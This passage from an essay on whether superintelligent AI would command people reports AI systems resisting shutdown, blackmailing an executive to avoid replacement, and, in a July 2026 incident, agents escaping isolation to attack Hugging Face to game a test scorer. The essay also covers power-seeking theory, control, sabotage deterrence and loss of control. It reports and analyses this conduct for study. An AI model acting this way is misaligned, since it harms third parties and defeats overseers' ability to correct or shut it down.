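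Newer evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks studying data on Anthropic's released and unreleased models, training runs and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main finding that since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, the pace without its help would have been about 1.2 times the old one.

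The estimate is shaky. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. The benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers, and models may improve faster on these than on messier work. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made checking harder, but said that publishing what drives the speed-up could show others how to achieve it.

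Anthropic's staff report far larger gains. In informal polls they estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. The company's engineers also ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Both figures can be roughly right while the company as a whole moves only about twice as fast. If AI speeds up a share *f* of the work by a factor *s*, the overall speed-up is

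1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

By Amdahl's law, doing half the work twelve times faster gives an overall speed-up of 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12), or about 1.8. Even if that half took no time, the overall speed-up would be only 2. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* names human code review as one of the slow steps at Anthropic.

In September 2026 Anthropic also published figures on how its work is divided between people and AI. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes the scale Anthropic used, which runs from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no human involved). At AL4 the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. By August, Claude worked at this level in 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, and no area had reached AL5. About 30,000 agents were at work on the company's main internal platform at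 any time, but they spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*.

None of this amounts to an intelligence explosion yet. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that more AI participation in research doesn't by itself show sustained improvement. A company that gives its researchers much better assistants might double its pace of research once and then stay at that pace. An explosion would require the improved models to raise the pace again, and the models after them to do the same. One doubling, measured over about a year, isn't enough to distinguish between these two cases.

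People still read METR's report very differently. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and notes that METR saw no clear bottleneck. METR has little confidence in its conclusion about bottlenecks, which it limits to the next 12 months. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell argues that even fully automated research could be limited by how much of it can happen in parallel. For example, if an experiment has ten stages and each depends on the one before, adding a million agents won't let the tenth start any earlier.

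The report weakens Thorstad's case for the near term, since Anthropic's models improved faster even though the easy ideas had presumably already been used. He may still be right to doubt that the acceleration can be sustained.

### When thinking is not enough

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, dispute the later stages of Bostrom's route. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish capability from power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same brains as people ten thousand years ago, but far more power, because they have better tools, knowledge and institutions. On this view, we can limit a machine's power by restricting what it can access, however capable it becomes.

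A machine in a hospital might work out how to cure arthritis but be unable to order laboratory supplies. If the hospital then gives it a budget and a laboratory, it becomes more powerful without becoming more intelligent.

Bostrom's side has a strong answer: the hospital will give the machine the budget. People want a cure for arthritis to be used, and a rival hospital may be less careful. People tend to give capable machines more access because the access makes them useful. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to extend that access slowly, especially where mistakes are serious, and to keep controls on it. This seems right for hospitals but less certain for AI companies, which have already put tens of thousands of agents to work on their own research.

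Experiments limit even a machine with access. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, four spent on design and analysis and six on waiting to see what happens to patients. A machine that did all the thinking instantly would still need six years. Most drugs that enter human trials fail, however, so it would save far more time than it could by thinking faster if it could choose better experiments, testing the one drug that works and skipping nine that don't. Experiments would therefore still limit a superintelligence, though later than they limit us.

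Hardware is another limit, since a chip factory takes years to build even with excellent planning. The Decoder reports that Anthropic lists a stall caused by energy or chip shortages as one of three possible futures, though Anthropic considers this unlikely. The speed-up that METR measured came without faster growth in training compute. So a chip shortage may not prevent a period of rapid improvement, but it would limit how many copies of the resulting machine could run.

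Chaotic systems resist prediction in a different way. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow until they swamp the forecast. If errors double every *d* days, a forecaster who starts with an error *e* and can tolerate an error *E* can see ahead for

*T* = *d* × log₂(*E*/*e*)

If the errors in a forecast double every two days, making the initial measurements a thousand times as accurate extends the forecast by only about 20 days, the time errors take to double ten times. If wars and elections behave like this, a machine could be vastly better at strategy than any general and still not be able to predict who will win a year ahead.

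Chaos reduces the value of a brilliant long-term plan and makes a takeover in which every step works as intended less believable. It is a much weaker objection to a machine that gains an advantage by adjusting faster than its opponents, who would face the same uncertainty. Such a machine wouldn't need to predict everything, just as a sailor who can't forecast each gust can still reach port by correcting her course.

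### Evidence on persuasion and hacking

Persuasion is the skill on Bostrom's list with the best experimental evidence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. The human persuaders included laypeople, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters who had helped choose the issues and been paid to prepare for about eight hours.

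The AI moved opinion more than any group did, beating laypeople by 8.2 points, the canvassers by 5.9 and the debaters by 4.6. After two four-hour sessions practising against the same AI, the debaters were still about 4 points behind.

In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who chatted about something neutral, those who talked to canvassers gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The share of people who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers. In Dahl's terms, where complete control is 1, the AI's power over whether a person donates exceeded the canvassers' by about 0.06.

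The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The conversations with the most factual claims changed minds most, and participants were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. So these results show that a machine can produce many ordinary arguments, not that it has discovered an irresistible one. That may be more worrying, because it doesn't require superintelligence.

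The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had disappeared. The researchers also found no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. A machine that relied on persuasion would have to keep talking to people, though hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week.

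Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The experiments don't refute this, because giving up some of a £1 bonus hardly counts as acting against one's own interests. But they do make it harder to argue that skilled people are already close to the limit of persuasion in general. Hackenburg and colleagues worry most about the companies that build the models and the campaigns that can afford them. If a political party won an election using AI canvassers, the power would go to the party rather than the AI.

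AI systems have also quickly become better at hacking. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in 2026 that the cyber tasks AI systems could complete on their own were rapidly getting longer, and that the newest systems were ahead of the earlier trend. Tests like these usually take place in simulated networks, but The Indian Express notes that autonomous agents were also behind several real hacking incidents in 2026.

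Hacking is the skill on Bostrom's list that would most directly give a machine access nobody had granted, so it weakens the claim that we can simply limit what a capable system can reach. Keeping that access is harder, because people can respond. If a machine breaks into a water company and shuts off the pumps, engineers can disconnect the network and run the pumps by hand, provided they still know how. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them. The machine's power would depend on how far attackers are ahead of defenders, which can't be measured by testing attacking skill alone.

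### One machine or many?

Even a machine with all these skills may have rivals. Good (1962) assumed at first that there might be several such machines, but thought it better to end up with one, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. Many people now hope instead that several machines would keep each other in check.

The market for AI looked crowded in early 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives ratings based on people's votes between the answers of different models. In March the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of each other. On the Elo scale, which comes from chess, a model that leads by *g* points should win a comparison with probability

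1 / (1 + 10^(−*g*/400))

A 22-point lead corresponds to winning about 53% of votes, which is far from a decisive strategic advantage. But votes on chatbot answers measure how much people like them, and they cover only models that companies have released. METR found that the recent acceleration at Anthropic showed up most clearly in models the company had not released. One company could therefore gain a dangerous lead while the public rankings stayed close.

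Bostrom thought a single winner fairly likely if the takeoff was fast, since the leading project could complete its takeoff before the next one began. If the takeoff lasts years, rivals have time to copy the leader's work, spy on it, hire away its staff and form alliances. People who disagree about whether one machine or many would dominate therefore disagree mainly about how fast the takeoff would be. Evidence that AI research is speeding up makes a single winner more likely.

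Governments might also stop anyone from gaining such power. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state seemed to be racing towards a superintelligence that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, then threaten the power supply, and finally bomb the data centres. Knowing this, each state would hold back. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think something like this balance already exists, because data centres are large, visible and easy to damage. They want states to stabilise it by agreeing on how they would escalate and building data centres away from cities.

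The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect because sabotaging a data centre only delays a project, whereas a country that launches a nuclear first strike still expects to be destroyed. A state that expected sabotage might also speed up its project or hide it. Rivals would have to know when a project had become dangerous. Even with Anthropic's permission, internal data and staff interviews, METR could only narrow the acceleration to between 1.3 and 3 times after 11 weeks. An intelligence agency would probably know less. If capability doubled every month, a rival that took three months to notice and act would face a system eight times as capable as the one it should have stopped.

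The proposal could help against a machine that already exists, but only if the machine needs a few huge data centres to run. A machine that had copied itself onto thousands of ordinary servers in different countries would be much harder to threaten. Before a superintelligent machine exists, the threat of sabotage mainly gives governments a reason not to build one.

Even if several superintelligent machines held each other in check, people wouldn't necessarily be safe from dominance. Suppose two machines ran separate water supplies in the irrigation valley and competed for customers. A farmer who disliked one machine's orders could buy from the other, but if the machines agreed to give the same orders, she would be no better off than with one. Good noticed how easily this could happen. He wrote that if the machines communicated closely enough, it would be a matter of definition whether we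 had one machine or several.

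## Would a superintelligent machine seek to command others?

A superintelligent machine might seek control over people and other machines even if it had no wish to rule, because they own things it could use and could get in its way. How far it would go depends on its goal and how its developers trained it. Theoretical arguments give some reason to expect power-seeking, but they don't show how common it would be. They better explain why a machine would stop others from interfering than why it would give them orders. AI systems have already resisted shutdown in tests, and in July 2026 hundreds of them took part in an attack on a company, with some assigning work to others.

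### Control as a means to something else

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a machine with a harmless goal may still do harm. A chess-playing robot, for example, can't play if somebody turns it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also has a reason to acquire resources, because it could play better with more of them. Omohundro thinks sufficiently advanced systems of any design would also tend to improve themselves and to protect their goals from modification. He calls these "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them, rather than urges or feelings.

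In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reported that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood the argument, though adults in his audiences had stood up, red in the face, to dispute it.

Bostrom (2012), in *The superintelligent will*, gave the general version, which he called the instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that sufficiently intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because these help achieve almost any final goal. The ones he discusses are survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, thinking better, having better technology and acquiring resources. He also defends the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. So a machine's intelligence wouldn't by itself make it kind or domineering.

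Although ruling over others is not on Bostrom's list, a superintelligent machine might seek to do it because other agents own most of the resources and can usually switch the machine off. Suppose the machine in the irrigation valley has a single goal, to keep the reservoir full. The farmers drain the reservoir, and the board can replace the machine with one that releases more water. The machine would meet its goal better if the farmers planted only what it told them to and the board could no longer replace it. It needn't enjoy giving orders, and it would have no reason to give the farmers any if a very wet winter kept the reservoir full whatever they planted.

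However, to prevent interference, the machine only has to take away people's ability to interfere, for example by stopping the board from meeting. It has a reason to command people only if it needs their work or their permission, for example if it needs the farmers to plant barley. A machine with enough robots could fence off the reservoir without commanding anyone.

A superintelligent machine has most reason to command people while it still depends on them but can't rely on them to cooperate. If they are willing to trade, it can pay them instead. A machine that needs a thousand tonnes of steel, for example, can buy it from a mill. That is probably cheaper than supervising every furnace, and it doesn't give the mill's owners a reason to organise against the machine. Command becomes more attractive if the mill refuses to sell or might cut off the supply later.

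### Power as having options

Alexander Turner and his colleagues turned part of this argument into mathematics in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), which they presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021. They model an agent that moves between states of the world and collects rewards. A reward function, which assigns a number to each state, stands in for the agent's goal. They define the power of a state, written POWER, roughly as

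POWER(*s*) = the best value the agent can achieve from state *s*, averaged over possible reward functions

Suppose a machine has to choose between two doors. The left door leads to room A, and the right door leads to a hall from which it can enter room B, C or D. It will stay for ever in whichever room it enters. If we draw each room's reward independently from the same distribution, each room is equally likely to be the best. Three of the four rooms are behind the right door, so the right door is the better choice under three quarters of reward functions.

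If the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of *n* rewards is *n*/(*n* + 1) on average, so POWER is 1/2 behind the left door and 3/4 behind the right. The share of reward functions that favour the right door is also 3/4, but this is a coincidence. A different distribution would change the average reward but not that share.

Now suppose the left door turns the machine off for good, while staying on lets it reach any of 99 other outcomes. If we draw the rewards in the same way, staying on is the better choice under 99% of reward functions, even though nobody has given the machine a survival instinct.

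The choice with more POWER isn't always the better one. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes a small world where going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with 2/3, yet north is the better move for only a third of reward functions. The same numbers apply to a building where a slow corridor leads to rooms B, C and D, and a slightly faster one leads only to B and C. The slow corridor offers more options, but an agent that wants to arrive soon should take it only if D is the best room.

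The theorem assumes that the world is finite and that the agent knows it completely and always chooses optimally. For end states like the rooms, the agent must also care about the distant future almost as much as the present. The larger set of options must contain a copy of the smaller one, as it does here because any of the three rooms could stand in for room A. Under these conditions, for at least half of the ways of shuffling the rewards among the states, the choice with more options is at least as likely to be optimal.

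None of this requires a second agent. A machine alone on an island could have a lot of POWER but no power in Dahl's sense. The theorem is relevant to command only if people control the machine's options, as the board does when it can switch the machine off.

The goals of real machines also differ greatly from random reward functions, because developers don't choose goals at random. If they train a machine to shut down when asked, they are aiming for one of the reward functions that favour the left door. Counting the other reward functions doesn't tell us whether the developers will succeed.

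Trained systems aren't optimal agents either, and Turner has cautioned against applying the theorem to them. In a 2022 essay, *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, he argued that rewards during training reinforce whatever thinking led to them, which need not produce a system that pursues reward. But in the same year he and Prasad Tadepalli showed that similar tendencies can appear in agents that are far from optimal, if changing a few settings can direct them toward many different outcomes. The mathematics still doesn't show which goals training will produce.

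In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to ask what a rational agent would tend to choose if its desires were picked at random. He finds that it would be biased towards leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires, and having more choices later. He doesn't find biases towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concludes that his results at best weakly support the claim that superintelligence would probably be catastrophic. Thorstad is also sceptical, and argues in *What power seeking theorems do not show* that the leading theorems face five challenges.

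A bias towards having more choices doesn't necessarily favour commanding others. A machine that seized the steel mill could decide what the mill produced, but other suppliers might refuse to trade with the machine, so it might have fewer choices overall. The theorems do counter one common objection, that a machine would seek power only if somebody had built a desire for power into it.

### Carlsmith's six premises

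The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues for concern without relying on such theorems. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), he avoids models in which the machine maximises a utility function, and he puts less weight than some others on very rapid self-improvement or on one actor coming to dominate the world. His argument has six premises about what will happen by 2070, and he gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones are true.

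| Premise | Estimate | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their situation | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
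| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended and very damaging ways | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. A fairly small change of mind could have that effect. For example, raising the third and fifth estimates from 40% to 60% would bring the result to about 11.6%. Anyone who slightly underestimates the probability of each of the six premises will also get a result that is much too low.

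According to *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), "highly capable" systems here must outperform the best humans at tasks that give people significant power today, such as scientific research, political strategy and persuasion. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to have similar skills, so someone who rejects his account of what a superintelligence could do might also reject Carlsmith's fifth premise.

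The fifth premise comes closest to machine dominance. If people have permanently lost all their power, they can't effectively refuse orders or remove the machines. But the premise doesn't require the machines to give orders. It would be true if machines killed everyone, or ignored people while taking over everything they need. The premise is also about power-seeking by AI systems in aggregate, so a large number of systems could disempower humanity even if none of them commanded the others.

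### Does the drive to dominate come from evolution?

*Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who thinks that stories about AI taking over the world project a "parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He says intelligence is the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, and the goal has to come from somewhere else.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, gave a biological version of this objection in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019. Human ancestors were violent primates who used their intelligence to gain status and reproduce, so people easily confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Zador and LeCun compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal fight but don't make it want to. Female Asian elephants are very intelligent and live in close groups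 without clear hierarchies. Orangutans are mostly solitary, and the females don't seek dominance. Since AI systems didn't evolve by natural selection, Zador and LeCun see no reason for them to have a survival instinct or a wish to rule.

When LeCun shared the article on Facebook, several AI researchers argued about it in the comments, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied with a toy problem in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off on its way, but the robot has a button that disables that person. A robot that maximizes its reward presses the button, even though nobody has given it emotions or a survival instinct.

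Suppose the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, and the person will switch the robot off with probability *p*. The robot can expect 1 − *p* if it leaves her alone and 1 if it disables her, so disabling her is better whenever *p* is above zero. LeCun's main answer was that only an unbelievably stupid designer would leave out a safeguard. If the designer adds a penalty *w* for disabling people, the robot gets 1 − *w* by disabling her, and it does so only when *w* is smaller than *p*. With a 5% chance of being switched off, a penalty of 0.1 is enough to stop it.

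Zador added that attacking people is risky because they may retaliate, which has the same effect as raising *w*. He said a robot too powerful to be threatened by retaliation would have many other ways to protect itself, such as putting an impenetrable force field around the off-switch. Russell answered that this was one of the things he was trying to prevent. A machine that shielded its off-switch this way would not have hurt anyone, but people would be unable to remove it.

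The main weakness of relying on safeguards is that the designer has to find a penalty for every way of avoiding shutdown, including those that only the machine has thought of. A penalty for disabling people, for example, doesn't stop a robot from hiding its off switch or talking someone out of using it. Russell proposed instead that machines should be uncertain about what people want, so that they leave alone the parts of the world whose value is unclear to them.

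LeCun thought designers could correct mistakes as they appeared, since a machine's objective is much easier to change than a person's. He pointed out that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell said this proved his point, because a very powerful system had been running with the wrong objective. Both seem right about this case, but Facebook could change the objective only because the system had no way of stopping it.

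LeCun also suggested building other machines to police any that went wrong, and argued that a specialised machine would always beat a general one. Yoshua Bengio was less sure. He noted that when one learning system judges another, the judge tends to be biased, and that training against a judge that never changes doesn't work well. He thought LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell wouldn't accept the remaining risk. Bengio also worried that even if safe designs existed, someone greedy might release a dangerous machine.

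LeCun also argued that if almost every goal gave an agent a strong reason to dominate others, orangutans would try to dominate each other more than they do. He concluded that goals adopted as means to other ends influence behaviour much less than built-in ones. Russell didn't directly answer this argument. However, a solitary animal that lives on scattered fruit gains little from controlling its neighbours and couldn't do it easily, whereas a machine that depends on other people's electricity could have more to gain from controlling them.

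Turner's later *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* often agrees with Russell and Bengio but finds that "confusion hangs thick in the air". Pinker, Zador and LeCun are right that intelligence doesn't come with a wish to rule, but this doesn't refute Russell's argument, because his robot doesn't need such a wish. Their objection also doesn't quite fit language models, which learn from human writing and could pick up human attitudes to power without having evolved.

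AI systems might also begin to evolve. If programs copy themselves with variations, those better at avoiding deletion and gaining resources will leave more copies. *The Selfish Machine*, co-written by Maarten Boudry, examines this worry. Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich think AI development currently resembles domestication, because people choose which systems to keep and can favour obedient ones, as breeders favour docile dogs. They accept that machines reproducing without human supervision could become dangerous. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds to three scientists who have since defended the worry in the journal PNAS, warning of "Evolvable AI". The disagreement is partly about how long people will control selection.

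### Superintelligence as a set of services

The engineer Eric Drexler questions the assumption that a superintelligence would be a single agent with goals of its own. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he points out that AI companies mostly develop systems for particular tasks. One system might translate documents, another might design circuits, and others might help develop new systems. Together they could eventually do everything a superintelligent agent could, including improving AI. But each would have a limited task and limited resources, and the collection wouldn't necessarily have goals of its own.

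Suppose the valley had separate services for forecasting rain, checking the pumps and proposing a watering schedule. The board could compare proposals from several schedulers and choose one. None of the services would have a reason to keep the board from meeting, since the scheduler's task would end once it delivered a schedule.

The main doubt is whether people would stop there. A board that has to approve a new schedule every hour will probably ask for one system that runs the whole valley, and companies are selling agents that carry out long tasks by themselves. Drexler doesn't deny that people could build such agents, but he argues that they don't have to in order to get the benefits of superintelligence. Services might also combine into something that behaves like an agent, though Drexler thinks designers can make collusion difficult, for instance by using systems with different training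 and tasks.

### Tests of shutdown resistance and blackmail

In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested whether language models would let a computer shut down before they had finished their work. Each model had to solve a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, it learned that asking for the next problem would shut down its machine. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish report that several leading models sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, even when instructed not to interfere. They did so up to 97% of the time in some versions of the test, but the rate varied a lot with the wording of the instructions and their position in the prompt.

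Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined an earlier version of the experiment and offered a simpler explanation. The models had one instruction to finish the problems and another to allow the shutdown, and it wasn't clear which took priority. When the researchers stated that allowing the shutdown did, the models they tested complied. This suggests that those models had misread the user's priorities, though it doesn't account for every later result. Even so, a machine whose only goal is to finish its maths problems can be hard to switch off, as Omohundro predicted.

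Blackmail is closer to command, because the blackmailer gets someone to do something they otherwise wouldn't. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch, Benjamin Wright and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere tested 16 models from several developers by having each handle email for an invented company. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the plan. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs.

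Some models also took harmful actions when the company's plans conflicted with their assigned goal, even though nobody threatened to replace them. In control runs with neither a threat nor a conflict, the models behaved safely. Direct instructions not to blackmail anyone made blackmail much less common but didn't eliminate it.

The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, and they knew of no such behaviour in real use. The models may have noticed that the scenario was contrived. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% where it concluded that it was a test. We can't be sure those conclusions reflect what drove its behaviour, but the difference counts against the idea that it was playing along with a test.

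Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute criticise this kind of research in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compare it with the work of researchers in the 1960s and 1970s who claimed to have taught apes language. Those researchers relied too much on striking anecdotes and read human intentions into the animals' behaviour, and Summerfield and colleagues see similar habits in work on AI "scheming". This seems a fair warning about how to explain AI behaviour, but the behaviour can still be harmful whatever the explanation, for example if an email assistant sends a blackmail threat because it has read many thrillers.

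### The Hugging Face attack of July 2026

In July 2026 AI agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being asked to. OpenAI was running a test in which each agent had to break into a piece of software through one particular flaw. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep apart. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them got in touch with each other through an unauthorised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Some 700 joined the attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR and Ryan Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

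Many of the agents had an impossible task. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into through the intended flaw. The agents therefore looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer. They expected it to check how they had obtained their answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. But OpenAI wasn't running that check.

Wijk and colleagues used AI systems to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 were looking for the scorer or information about it, 66 had a broader interest in gaining access or passwords, and 44 were exploring opportunistically. An agent could have several motives, and the researchers did not have time to check the classifications in detail.

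This is some of the best real-world evidence for instrumental convergence so far. A goal as narrow as passing a test led the agents to gain access to other people's computers, often without a clear idea of how it would help. They don't seem to have wanted to harm or rule anyone.

The incident fits less well with a drive for self-preservation. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would almost certainly make them fail their own tasks, so that others could learn from the results. Omohundro's reasoning can explain why an agent that believed it had already failed would volunteer, since it had little to protect, but not why it would want to help the others. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which may be why.

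Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. The investigators found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none in which it did.

The incident also raises a difficulty for Drexler's proposal. Hundreds of the agents joined a common project even though they had separate, limited tasks and were supposed to be isolated, much like services. But about 95% of them were copies of the same model, and many had closely related tasks, so they lacked the variety Drexler wants. The incident therefore shows the danger of giving thousands of copies a similar problem and some way to communicate, rather than a failure of the safeguards he describes.

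Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and read about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. There was so much material that they had to leave most of the analysis to AI agents, which made mistakes. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. The main model was unavailable for further tests. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report, though the investigators say they disclosed any important removals in it. A commenter on the report's forum post, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, called OpenAI's terms too restrictive and argued for the kind of access that US transport accident investigators have.

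### Did any agent command the others?

One agent came fairly close to commanding others. It inherited its research from an earlier agent with the same task and soon decided to delegate instead of doing everything itself. It sent hundreds of assignments, roughly 10% of all those on the message board while it was active. Other agents passed its work further down, and nine of the 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues checked at random had at some point received an assignment that started with it. An orchestrator manages other agents because its user asks it to, but nobody had given this agent that authority.

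The coordinator also appointed recruiters, who looked for agents that were nearly out of time and persuaded them to run risky experiments. One agent promised to take part, reasoning that "we should obey collective", but then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its word, arguing that the first agent had already spoiled its own chances and that the result would help hundreds of others. The reluctant agent reasoned that the result mattered more to the others than its remaining chances did to it. It appears to have given in, although the investigators couldn't confirm that it ran the experiment.

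In Dahl's terms, the others had power over this agent if their pressure made it much more likely to go ahead. Pressure probably made less difference to most of the agents that joined the Hugging Face attack. Only 25 of the 100 agents mentioned an assignment or a division of labour among their reasons, while nearly all had their own reason for wanting to learn about the scorer. Many would presumably have joined as soon as they heard that the attack was working, so an order to join would have made little difference to them.

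Agents could also overrule each other. When one proposed emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, another objected that this would be social engineering, meaning tricking a person into helping, and the first agent dropped the idea. Another agent announced a plan and gave the rest about 40 seconds to object, which left them almost no real chance to do so. After a case of mistaken identity, at least 19 agents began signing their messages cryptographically so that others could check who had issued an instruction or a veto. They had sent 429 signed messages by the end of 13 July, though at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

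The coordinator directed other agents but didn't dominate them. They could ignore its assignments, and the investigators don't describe it punishing any agent for refusing. It paid some attention to the attack on Hugging Face and assigned a little of the work, but other agents led the attack. Those leaders couldn't protect themselves from removal either. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process had ended their runs. The analysis identified eleven agents as the most important coordinators of the attack, and none of them was still running by early that day.

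## Could machines come to command people without a takeover?

Machines could come to command people without seizing power if people handed over decisions one at a time until they could no longer take them back, a process usually called gradual disempowerment. How likely this is depends mostly on whether people could still use their property and their votes once hardly anyone needed their work. A few people might also use obedient machines to rule everybody else, but then those people would dominate, at least at first, rather than the machines.

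### Loss of control in reports and rules

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers control lost once regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. It mostly discusses *active* loss of control, in which AI systems undermine people's efforts to control them, for example by disabling monitoring software. This requires the ability to evade control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives the systems the chance, such as one with access to cloud computing.

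In *passive* loss of control, people rely on AI for so many decisions that they stop exercising control, and the machine doesn't have to resist anyone. The irrigation machine came to control the valley this way, as the farmers forgot how to work the sluices and it did nothing hostile. The Safety Report discusses passive loss only in a footnote and part of its section on human autonomy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* covers both kinds. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology expects loss of control to emerge gradually rather than all at once.

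Which cases count as loss of control depends on how the definition is worded. As *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) notes, the Safety Report's 2025 edition required "no clear path to regaining control". The valley's board has a clear path, since it can vote to switch the machine off and accept a ruined harvest. Under the 2026 wording, the loss of that harvest is enough for the case to count. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) classifies incidents by whether regaining control is "extremely costly" or "impossible", and adds that even the impossible cases won't always end in extinction. The difference matters less for dominance, because the board can't effectively remove the machine if it can't withstand the loss of the harvest.

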